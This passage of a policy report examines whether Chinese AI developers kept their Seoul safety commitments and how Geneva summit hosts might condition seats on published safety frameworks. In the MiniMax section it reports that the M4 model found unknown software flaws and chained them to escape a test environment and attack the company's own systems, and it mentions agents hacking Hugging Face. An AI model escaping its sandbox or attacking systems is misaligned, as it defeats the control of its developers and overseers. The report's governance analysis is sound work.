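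William Nordhaus studied a related problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries have a reason to join a climate agreement and then do little, because they benefit from other countries' emissions cuts. He proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, voluntary agreements without penalties achieved little. A small tariff was enough to bring most regions into a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, but much higher carbon prices were hard to sustain even with larger tariffs.

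The comparison supports a modest request, because what members will agree to do depends on what they lose by staying out. A summit host has little leverage, since it can only withhold a seat that the company may not have wanted, whereas a tariff takes money from countries outside the club whether or not they wanted to join.

### Status as a motive

The model treats a seat as a commercial benefit, but governments sometimes make concessions for status that brings them no obvious profit. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston gives an example in *Social States* (2008), a study of China in international institutions from 1980 to 2000. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, although the treaty limited its ability to modernise a fairly small arsenal. Johnston argued that threats and side payments did not explain the decision well, and that China's diplomats cared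 about being seen as a responsible major power and did not want to stand out as the country that blocked a popular treaty.

Johnston wrote about states and their diplomats, not companies, and shareholders do not usually reward MiniMax for behaving like a responsible power. His argument may still apply indirectly, because Chinese officials have a say in whether a company attends or signs. If they thought having a Chinese company on the Geneva seat list reflected well on the country, they might encourage a company to publish what the Swiss asked for.

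The status that comes with an invitation can also create a problem for the host. Chinese officials could take the public rejection of a well-known company as an insult to China and tell the other companies to stay at home. The host would be wiser to publish only the names of companies that met the condition, and to tell the rest privately and early that they did not.

Johnston also distinguished social pressure from persuasion, in which people change their minds. He expected pressure to work best in front of a large audience and persuasion to work best in small groups that meet repeatedly. A public seat list provides the audience, while the preparatory meetings are a better place for persuasion if Chinese engineers attend them. This is another reason to keep those meetings open to companies that have made no commitments.

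### What the Swiss hosts have said

Swiss officials have described the Geneva summit as open to almost everyone. The day after Switzerland secured it, Thomas Schneider, an ambassador at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, told delegates in New Delhi that Switzerland looked forward to working with all countries and all stakeholders from "north, south, east and west" (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). He called the Swiss "only" facilitators. In August 2026, the office published a page that listed the private sector among the participants and set no safety condition for companies. There the office also said that the preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, would be open to businesses.

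Schneider also said that Switzerland would build on the results of earlier summits and try not to duplicate existing instruments. That would favour using the Seoul commitments over writing a new pledge. But the Swiss may also want their own text. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) includes a section headed "AI codex from Switzerland" in its report on a speech by Albert Rösti, the minister in charge.

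Rösti is unlikely to want a demanding condition. In July he supported international governance of AI as long as it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). In the September speech he said the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. That goal would probably make him reluctant to exclude a large developer from the closed session.

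In October, Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported that members from every parliamentary group were calling for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, opposed a motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 others to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe AI risks, although it shared some of their concerns, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Andrey's *Parldigi direkt* (2026) reported that the Council does support a broader motion from all groups for a more ambitious and better-funded summit.

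Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backs that motion, also wants independent testing, because developers still mostly test their own models. He suggests that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could become a testing body whose results count internationally. The idea is sensible for the longer term, and Beijing might accept a Swiss institute more readily than an American or British one, but building the expertise by June looks very difficult.

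A conditional seat could suit this divided government, since it asks more of companies than a declaration does and needs neither a treaty nor a law. It would also address a complaint from the Swiss consultations. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a round table with 42 participants and 52 substantive written submissions. Participants wanted to know how organisers choose whom to invite, and several warned against a "closed club". A published condition would at least tell companies how to get in. The summary also recommends setting up, before the summit, a way to track results, which any conditional seat would need.

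One written submission urged Switzerland to engage China actively, because Swiss neutrality is credible only if Switzerland works with both China and the United States. So far, most of the people shaping the agenda come from outside China. The listed round table participants include staff from Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia but nobody from a Chinese AI developer.

Sponsoring the summit should not exempt a company from the condition. The Federal Council (2026) has ruled out any sponsor influence on the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The ministries' internal papers required sponsors to have a sufficient connection to Switzerland and promised all interested parties equal treatment. The Swiss could extend the Federal Council's rule by stating that sponsorship does not count towards a place in the closed session.

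The budget limits what the organisers can check. The Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, while the ministries put the British summit at roughly 43 million. The Swiss budget could cover a few officials reading a dozen safety frameworks, but not tests of a dozen models. To save on security, the ministries also proposed a meeting of ministers instead of heads of government, accepting that it would probably attract less attention. A seat in Geneva may therefore be worth somewhat less to a company than one at Bletchley or Paris, which is another reason to keep the request small.

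### A timetable for Geneva

The following example timetable shows one way to fit a condition into the time left before the summit. The Swiss government has not announced anything like it. The example covers one closed session on the risks of advanced models, with about 12 places for companies. Exhibitions, panels and preparatory events would stay open to everyone.

| Date | What the Swiss hosts do | What a company does |
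|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | Publish the rule and a checklist, invite companies and write to the Chinese ministries | Begins its internal approvals |
| 26 February | Open the drafting group to signatories | Signs the Seoul commitments, if it has not already, and names its delegates |
| 31 March | Confirm which model the tests must cover | Names its most capable released model |
| 30 April | Start checking documents | Publishes its safety framework and a summary of test results |
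| 14 May | Tell each company privately what is missing | Begins corrections |
| 28 May | Close the file | Publishes any corrections |
| 7 June | Publish the seat list and the checklist results for companies on it | Confirms its delegates |
| 21–22 June | Hold the closed session | Attends |

The February date for naming delegates falls after the Chinese New Year holiday and gives them more than 16 weeks to get permission to travel. The company can also name a substitute who already has permission. It has 15 weeks from the invitation to publish its framework, much less than the first Seoul signatories had, but it can now borrow from the frameworks of many other developers. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish their frameworks long ago.

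The checklist should include only questions that two officials would answer the same way, such as whether a framework sets a threshold for help with biological weapons. Officials could disagree about whether the threshold is a good one, so the Swiss would have to leave that to outside experts or to the discussion in the room.

Zhipu has already signed, so it would mainly have to publish. If its framework arrived on 30 April without thresholds, the Swiss would tell it on 14 May, and it could still get its place by adding them within the next two weeks. DeepSeek would have to both sign and publish, but outsiders can already test its open models. Alibaba might decide that a morning with ministers was not worth the trouble. It could still send people to the panels and to AI for Good, which was expected in Geneva from 21 to 25 June, according to the ministries' papers.

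The Swiss would have to be ready to hold the session without any Chinese company. If a host waives the condition in the last week, to avoid empty chairs or to please a famous founder, every company learns that it can ignore the next condition. If the session would fail without Chinese companies, the hosts should ask for less in January and keep to it.

After the summit, Switzerland could pass the signatures, frameworks and checklist results to the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host. It would be better to agree on this before 15 January, so that Switzerland can tell companies in the invitation that the next host will look at whether they kept their promises.

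## Checking whether Chinese signatories kept their commitments

As far as is publicly known, none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments has published the safety framework it promised by February 2025. By the simplest measure, all three have failed to keep their commitments. But a host deciding whom to invite needs to know more than whether a company has published a framework, because a company can publish an empty one, or test its models seriously and publish nothing.

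### A five-step test

A host could ask five questions about each company and answer them from public documents:

1. Is the company on the official list of signatories?
2. Did it publish a safety framework by the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025?
3. Does the framework define thresholds for intolerable risk?
4. Has the company applied the framework to a model it has released, and disclosed the results?
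5. Has anyone outside the company checked those results?

The host should answer all five questions even if a company fails an early one. A company without a framework may still publish test results for a particular model, and those results may matter more to the public than the framework would. The host should also record a late framework as late rather than missing, so that companies that miss the deadline still have a reason to publish one.

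The last question goes a little further than the Seoul text, which requires companies to explain what part outsiders play in checking them but does not require an outside check of every model. A company that fails only that question has not necessarily broken a promise. The test also cannot show in advance whether a company would stop developing a dangerous model.

### Who has published a framework

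By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR. The 12 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the South Korean internet company NAVER and G42. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, the American start-up Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates.

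Nine months later, in December 2025, the same six companies were still missing from METR's list of published frameworks. OpenAI and xAI had replaced early versions with finished ones, but no new company had published a framework. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that were already willing to publish, but to have had little effect after it passed.

MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before the Paris summit. Nvidia and Magic joined the list on the same day, and both had frameworks by March. Short notice might excuse a delay of a few weeks or months, but hardly one that lasted until the end of the year.

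All three Chinese signatories missed the deadline and had still not complied in December, compared with three of the other 17. The difference is large, but three companies are a small sample, and non-Chinese companies, including Mistral, also failed to comply.

The evidence for 2026 is best for Zhipu. A review by the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June, found that Zhipu still had not published a framework, almost 16 months after the deadline. The review did not cover MiniMax or 01.AI. When MiniMax launched its M4 model in December, news coverage described safety tests and restrictions but no framework. 01.AI is the hardest of the three to judge because little is publicly known about its safety work. A host would first have to ask whether it still develops frontier models.

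Zhipu and MiniMax might make a similar argument, since the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That argument is getting weaker. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reported that Zhipu's co-founder Jie Tang predicted in June 2026 that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. Mythos can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. MiniMax's launch announcement placed M4 at the frontier "of both Chinese and open-source models", which is a narrower claim than matching the best model in the world. But if a company advertises its models as frontier models, it should expect a summit host to treat them as frontier models.

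### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The most detailed outside comparison of Chinese and Western developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute used public documents and a survey of the companies to gather evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

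Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud business each received a D- overall, and DeepSeek received an F. None of the three had published a framework. The table compares their grades with those of several Western companies.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
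| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies did worst on the subjects that the Seoul commitments address. An F for risk assessment means the panel saw little sign of serious testing for dangerous capabilities. On current harms, which include privacy and performance on standard safety benchmarks, Zhipu and Alibaba scored just below Google DeepMind and above Meta. This fits with the regulator's focus on content and data.

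Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also answered. The reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it for some safety research and for preparing to handle incidents. Its overall grade still fell from the D it received in the previous edition.

The Future of Life Institute, which issued these grades, campaigns for stronger limits on advanced AI. One of the six graded areas is whether companies have a strategy for preventing human extinction or a similar catastrophe, so a company that thinks this risk is remote will score badly in that area whatever its other practices. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators. A host could reasonably use the institute's evidence, which is public, without making its grades an entry requirement.

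The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line, which complicates any comparison with Western companies. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and found that frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

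These changes may be more serious than a missing document. The Seoul text lets a company revise its framework if it publishes its reasons, but the company's promise to stop if it cannot reduce a risk enough still applies, even if its rivals carry on. An official who checked only whether a framework existed would pass all four companies and fail Zhipu, which never published a pause pledge and so had none to weaken. A fair check would compare each framework with its earlier versions and ask every company the same questions.

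### Is public disclosure a fair measure of Chinese companies?

A Chinese developer might object that it answers to its own government, which can ask for documents that foreigners never see. Developers must register chatbots and similar services with the Cyberspace Administration, a process that includes a security assessment, before offering them to the Chinese public. A company without a public framework may therefore still have internal procedures. Until recently, Chinese regulators and customers also rewarded published safety documents less than their Western counterparts did.

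This is a good objection to grading DeepSeek or Alibaba on a promise that neither made, but a weak defence for Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which promised to publish. The Seoul text gives a company's home government a special role in sharing sensitive details but does not allow a company to show its framework only to that government. If Chinese law had prevented publication, the companies could have said so.

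Chinese law also does not seem to impose the same requirements as the summit commitments. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing. According to the summary, China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". A regulator's approval of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that anyone tested whether the model could help with biological weapons.

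The Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly thought that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, and they called complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity". That seems a little harsh, since these companies would run real risks by getting ahead of their regulators. But a host would expect any company to follow the law, whether or not it had signed a commitment.

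The fairest approach is probably to be strict about what information a company discloses but flexible about its form. A framework should count if it contains the required information, even if it is in Chinese or built from documents the company already files in China. Test results from a Chinese institute should also count if the institute names the model and describes the tests.

### Tests by China's state-linked academy

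CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, is the most obvious source of such results. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance to get companies to take part. In July 2025 it released assessments of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reported that CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

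The academy has a stake in the industry's success, yet it put 11 of the 15 models in the two worst categories. In another test, the academy and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories of content. The academy also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate the model.

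It did not name that model, and Ding found that the academy had anonymised most of its results. This makes them much less useful to a host, which might know that Zhipu submitted four models but not whether the one it cares about was among the riskiest. The July 2025 tests are also only partly relevant because they covered the safety and security of models that write code, which overlaps with cyberattacks but not with biological weapons or models evading human control.

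In 2026 the academy invited companies to register for tests in June and July. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. A company that chooses which models to register may leave out the ones it worries about. A certificate would be a better outside check if it came with the full results and the academy had picked the company's most capable model itself.

The companies should be able to overcome this anonymity easily if they want to. Zhipu could ask the academy for permission to publish its own results under the model's name. If Zhipu refused to do this for a model that had done well, a host might start to wonder whether any of the models had done well.

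### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek, which had never signed the Seoul commitments, was the first of the leading Chinese developers to produce a detailed framework for severe risks. On 3 December 2026, it published a summary of its policy for managing "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced general-purpose models. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reported that DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

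DeepSeek treats releasing a model's weights differently from offering the model through a website or API. Once anyone can download the weights, the company has much less control over their use, and its server filters do not apply to downloaded copies. It therefore plans to test every model intended for open release without those filters (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). The tests measure a model's capabilities, its tendency to use them and the effect of safeguards (凤凰网, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*, 2026).

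In each of the four areas, DeepSeek compares the new model with existing ones and assigns it to a tier. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* gives the clearest description in English.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the risk against red lines, apply safeguards and get committee approval |
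| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show and record a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and get committee approval |

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. A new ethics committee of at least seven people oversees this process. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts.

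The tiers depend on what competitors have already released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and the strongest closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs the extra analysis. If another company then releases an open model that scores 75, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1. This has some logic, since a second model adds little danger when people can already download a better one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier, and the accepted level of danger could keep rising.

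The red lines are supposed to prevent this, so their placement matters a great deal. The press accounts describe how a model is compared with a red line, but they give no example of a result that would cross one. They discuss decisions about releasing models, whereas the Seoul text also requires a company to stop developing a model if it cannot reduce the risks enough. The record of the safety margin is internal, so outsiders would have to trust that it exists.

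刘 noted that it is not yet known whether companies will enforce their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek's first L3 model would be a good test. Until then, the policy deserves partial credit for setting thresholds but none for applying them, because accounts of the policy include no results for a named model.

### MiniMax's restricted release of M4

MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments and is not known to have published a framework, but in December 2026 it restricted its M4 model after finding that the model was dangerous. It launched M4 through its API and coding product without releasing the weights. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reported that the weights would follow after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which the company hoped to finish within weeks.

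MiniMax had disclosed worrying results from M4. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article, reports that M4 had broken modern encryption schemes that had survived expert review without any publicly reported break. M4 had also found serious unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software, and had combined several flaws to escape from a test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax strengthened those systems in response.

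MiniMax limited some of M4's cyber capabilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China. It had earlier decided to keep MIM, a model it used for research on breaking codes, internal. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reported that researchers could apply for access to MIM, but that there was no public version. It added that the broken schemes came from competitions and research and were not the standards that protect most internet traffic.

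MiniMax did some of what a framework is meant to ensure when it looked for a severe risk, disclosed what it found and changed the release. But without published thresholds, nobody can say whether M4 crossed one or how MiniMax would treat the next model. The public also doesn't know who the third-party evaluators are, what they will test or whether a bad result would keep the weights private.

MiniMax may also have a commercial reason to withhold M4's weights, since selling access to a model is easier when customers cannot download it and run it themselves. The company had released the weights of M2 and M2.5 but held back those of M2.7 in the spring of 2026, which *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades*, published by ciw.news, attributed to business strategy. The detailed security findings make M4 look different from M2.7. The safety explanation will become much stronger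 if MiniMax releases the weights after the evaluations, as it said it would. If the delay stretches from weeks to a year with no published results, the commercial explanation will become much stronger instead.

The table gives the results of the five-step test in early December 2026, with DeepSeek added for comparison.

| Step | Zhipu AI | MiniMax | 01.AI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Yes, May 2024 | Yes, February 2025 | Yes, February 2025 | No |
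| Framework by the deadline | No, and none known since | No, and none known since | No, and none known since | No deadline applied; summary in December 2026 |
| Thresholds defined | No | No | No | Partly; tiers are public but the red lines are unclear |
| Applied to a released model, with results | Little evidence | Partly; some M4 results, but no framework | No evidence | Not yet |
| Outside check | Partly; four models in the academy's 2025 tests | Promised for M4 | No evidence | Partly; two models in the academy's 2025 tests |

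DeepSeek never signed the commitments, but since its announcement it has come closer to producing the required document than any of the three Chinese signatories. For the Geneva summit, DeepSeek would mostly need to sign, spell out its red lines and publish test results. Zhipu and 01.AI still have nearly all the work to do.

### What prompted DeepSeek and MiniMax

If signing had caused Chinese companies to adopt safety measures, the signatories would probably have adopted them first. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, and according to 每日经济新闻, it attributed its safety policy to rapid progress in AI and growing research on the risks of frontier models. Something other than signing therefore probably prompted the policy.

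Foreign law may well have influenced DeepSeek's document. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, also uses the term "systemic risks" and names cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's list is almost the same but omits radiological and nuclear risks. The code also calls for a safety margin. The similarity could come from shared research, but a company that wants European customers has an obvious reason to write a document that European officials will recognise. The Future of Life Institute observed that Western developers published and updated fuller frameworks as American and EU deadlines approached.

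Chinese influences are just as visible in DeepSeek's policy. China's 2023 trial rules on ethics review in science and technology require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to have an ethics committee of at least seven people. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size. *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (数码风物志, 2026), which Sina Finance labels as AI-generated, says that DeepSeek also drew on a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That is plausible, but a host should check it against DeepSeek's own document.

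DeepSeek also had reason to worry about what Beijing might do to open models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed new export limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Concern about American models such as Mythos had added to the pressure. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might change soon. DeepSeek's business and reputation depend on open models, so it could have hoped that strict rules of its own would make official ones less likely. Its policy defends open release, which fits this motive well.

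Export controls alone do not explain the timing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies had clearance by October, when a state-linked account also said that AI companies could keep commercialising their models "as usual". The companies may still have been preparing for stricter rules or responding to private advice from officials.

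MiniMax may have acted mainly because its model attacked the company's own systems, which a developer would recognise as a problem with or without a summit commitment. Its decision to offer the restricted capabilities only to institutions in China suggests that national security also played a part, since a purely commercial or scientific programme would have had little reason to exclude foreign researchers. The restriction to China is also awkward for a Western host because it could prevent foreign testing institutes from examining the version they would most want to see.

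Both companies may have wanted to win customers and improve their standing, but the evidence for these motives is weaker. After the American order against DeepSeek's products, a safety policy might reassure other governments and help a company get invited to Geneva. But no public evidence links either company's decision to a summit, and the Swiss had not offered invitations in return for such measures.

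Ma wrote that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, which did not sign at Seoul, had also reportedly announced new restrictions to curb misuse. The Global Times has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible, but the pattern fits other reporting. Two days before DeepSeek's announcement, Thorbecke (2026) argued in the column *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow. Since signatories and non-signatories acted within weeks of each other, a shared cause such as more capable models or pressure from regulators is a more likely explanation than a pledge that only some of them made.

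The Future of Life Institute's grades also suggest that signing made little difference. Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, scored 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Alibaba, which had not signed, scored 0.87. The index includes the commitments among its indicators, so the signature itself may account for part of Zhipu's lead. Zhipu did answer the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. But the signature need not have caused the reply, because a company that wants recognition abroad is more likely both to sign a foreign pledge and to answer a foreign questionnaire.

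Signing may have had more effect on companies outside China. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments cannot explain those, but several other companies published theirs in the weeks around the Paris deadline. A public promise with a deadline probably helped them. The Chinese signatories had the same deadline but published none, perhaps because fewer customers, employees and journalists were asking them for one.

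As hosts, Swiss officials could learn more by asking DeepSeek which laws and texts it had in mind when it wrote its policy, and asking MiniMax whether its Seoul promise came up when it decided to restrict M4. The answers might be self-serving, but internal documents or the names of the people who made the decision would help test them. It would also be informative if Zhipu or MiniMax published a framework shortly after receiving an invitation that required one, especially if 01.AI, without such an invitation, did not.

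## Responding to a broken commitment

No company is publicly known to have lost a seat at an AI summit, or its place on the list of signatories, for missing the Paris deadline. Mistral was one of the six signatories that still had not published a framework in December 2025. Two months later, it was on the speaker list for Prime Minister Modi's round table with chief executives, one of the more exclusive meetings at the New Delhi summit.

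### The UK's record as keeper of the list

The UK government publishes the list of signatories but does not appear to have a procedure for removing a company. The update log on the list's page recorded no removals as of June 2026.

In July 2025 an MP asked what the government was doing to make sure all the Seoul signatories honoured their commitments. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered that the government expected them to. She added that the AI Security Institute, the renamed AI Safety Institute, was talking to all major developers about their frameworks. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes the exchange in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clark mentioned no deadline or penalty, and it is unclear whether the "major developers" included any from China.

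Another question that day was about Google, which had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), Clark repeated her answer and welcomed Google's latest framework, but she did not say whether Google had broken its promise. In August, 60 British lawmakers said in an open letter that it had, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

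MPs have continued to question the government about voluntary commitments. In May 2026, one pressed the minister Kanishka Narayan to replace them with enforceable standards. Narayan pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). In September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to ask him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she raised the possibility of new legal requirements. Neither exchange addressed what should happen to a signatory that breaks its existing commitments.

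It has also become less clear which part of the government would act. The technology department that published the list is being broken up, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moves AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. The list has probably gone with them, but the announcement does not mention it.

### Five possible responses

The mildest response is a private letter asking the company what has happened. This should come first, because the host may not know why a company has published nothing. For example, 01.AI may have stopped building frontier models, while Zhipu may be waiting for a ministry's approval. Answering the letter takes the company's lawyers a few hours, and sending it takes the host even less time. But a company can reply politely for months while nobody outside knows there is a problem, so the letter should set a date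 by which the host expects a proper answer.

The next step is a public note beside the company's name, such as "no framework published as of 1 June 2027". A government's note might have more effect than METR's public list of missing frameworks has had, because customers and journalists would treat it as official. Investors in Zhipu and MiniMax might also ask about it. The host would have to get every entry right and put up with complaints from companies and perhaps their embassies.

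A gentler version would link to each company's framework and leave a blank where there is none. It still makes sense for the Geneva seat list to name only the companies that qualified, since an applicant may never have promised anything. The signatories promised publicly, so it would be less unfair to embarrass them with a note on their list.

A host could also withhold speaking slots and places in closed sessions. The company would lose its best chance to talk to ministers, and the host would lose a participant it may have badly wanted in those sessions. But the company's staff could still attend the rest of the summit, so the two sides would stay in touch. This is probably the strongest response a host can use on its own without doing itself much harm.

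Removal from the list would be more public, and it would end the association with Google and Microsoft that made the signature valuable to a company like Zhipu. A Swiss host could not do it alone, because the UK keeps the list. The UK would have to shorten the list and admit that part of what it announced at Seoul had failed. Removal would also release the company from its promise. Zhipu could then reasonably answer any question about its missing framework by saying that it was no longer a signatory. The UK should therefore keep a public record of former signatories and why they left.

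The last response is to exclude the company entirely. A Chinese company could regain much of the lost visibility at conferences in Shanghai or Wuzhen, but the host would have a harder time replacing its contact with the company. Officials should want MiniMax's engineers at the summit, for example, to answer questions about M4's attack on the company's own systems. Exclusion makes more sense for a company that lied about its test results or released a model after deciding that the risk was intolerable.

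When a promised document is missing, a mild response that companies can expect is likely to work better than a severe one that hosts rarely use. The model of when a company benefits from keeping a promise represents this effect with q, the chance that the company loses its seat after a breach.

### Why hosts hesitate

A host that punishes a company harms its own summit, while most of the benefit goes to later hosts, whose guests will take the rules more seriously. The host may also care little about the promise. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* describes how the theme has moved from existential risk at Bletchley to innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social effects in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. An Indian official preparing a summit on development had little reason to risk political goodwill over a British and Korean safety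 text.

Hosts also want famous guests. Before Bletchley, RUSI's *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, noted that the organisers were under enormous time pressure to secure an impressive guest list. For the Geneva summit, Switzerland's Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate, and her tasks include recruiting high-level participants from Switzerland and abroad. Journalists will notice who attended, but few will check whether the guests published their frameworks on time.

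The UK also has reason to be cautious because its AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release. A public finding that Google had broken its commitments might make access harder to get next time, and the UK may well consider that access more useful than a tidy list of signatories. This would explain why Clark answered two questions about compliance by describing discussions with developers.

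All of these are reasons to agree on the response before anyone knows which companies will need it.

### The charge of unequal treatment

If a host excluded Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI for not publishing safety frameworks, Chinese officials could point out that METR lists three other signatories without one: Mistral (France), Inflection (United States) and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). A rule applied only to Chinese companies would be hard to describe as a safety rule, and it would give Beijing a good argument for telling other companies not to sign.

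France was the host when the deadline passed, and a French company, Mistral, was among those that missed it. There is no evidence that this affected how France treated the others, but it would have been awkward for French officials to welcome Mistral in Paris while turning Zhipu away.

The best answer to the charge is one published rule for every signatory, with the same deadline, checklist and consequences. This would put pressure on the hosts' own companies. Under such a rule, France would have had to keep Mistral out of its closed sessions. The United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, would have to exclude the Technology Innovation Institute if the institute had still published nothing. The UK would need to decide whether London-based Google DeepMind had disclosed enough about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

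None of the 20 signatories is Swiss, so Switzerland could introduce the rule in Geneva without excluding a national champion. Of the hosts since Bletchley, only India could have done this as comfortably. The rule could still be difficult for Switzerland, because the excluded companies might be large investors there.

The host would also have to judge borderline cases, such as IBM and Samsung, consistently. If the Swiss accepted IBM's summary of its existing practices, they would have to accept a similar one from Zhipu.

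A single rule would still affect Chinese companies more, since none of the Chinese signatories met the deadline. This is more a problem of appearance than of fairness, provided that the companies get proper notice. The host could set a new deadline for everyone and help companies understand what the framework must contain. This would excuse more than two years of delay, but that seems reasonable because no government ever told the signatories that missing the first deadline would have consequences.

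The rule should also cover companies that never signed. If Zhipu lost its place in the closed session for failing to publish a framework, while Alibaba kept its place because it had promised nothing, other companies would learn not to sign.

### How the UN Global Compact removes companies

The UN Global Compact is a voluntary initiative in which companies pledge to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It has thousands of members and, like the summits, no mandate to monitor what they do. Yet it routinely removes companies, because membership depends on filing a report and it is easy to check whether a company has filed one.

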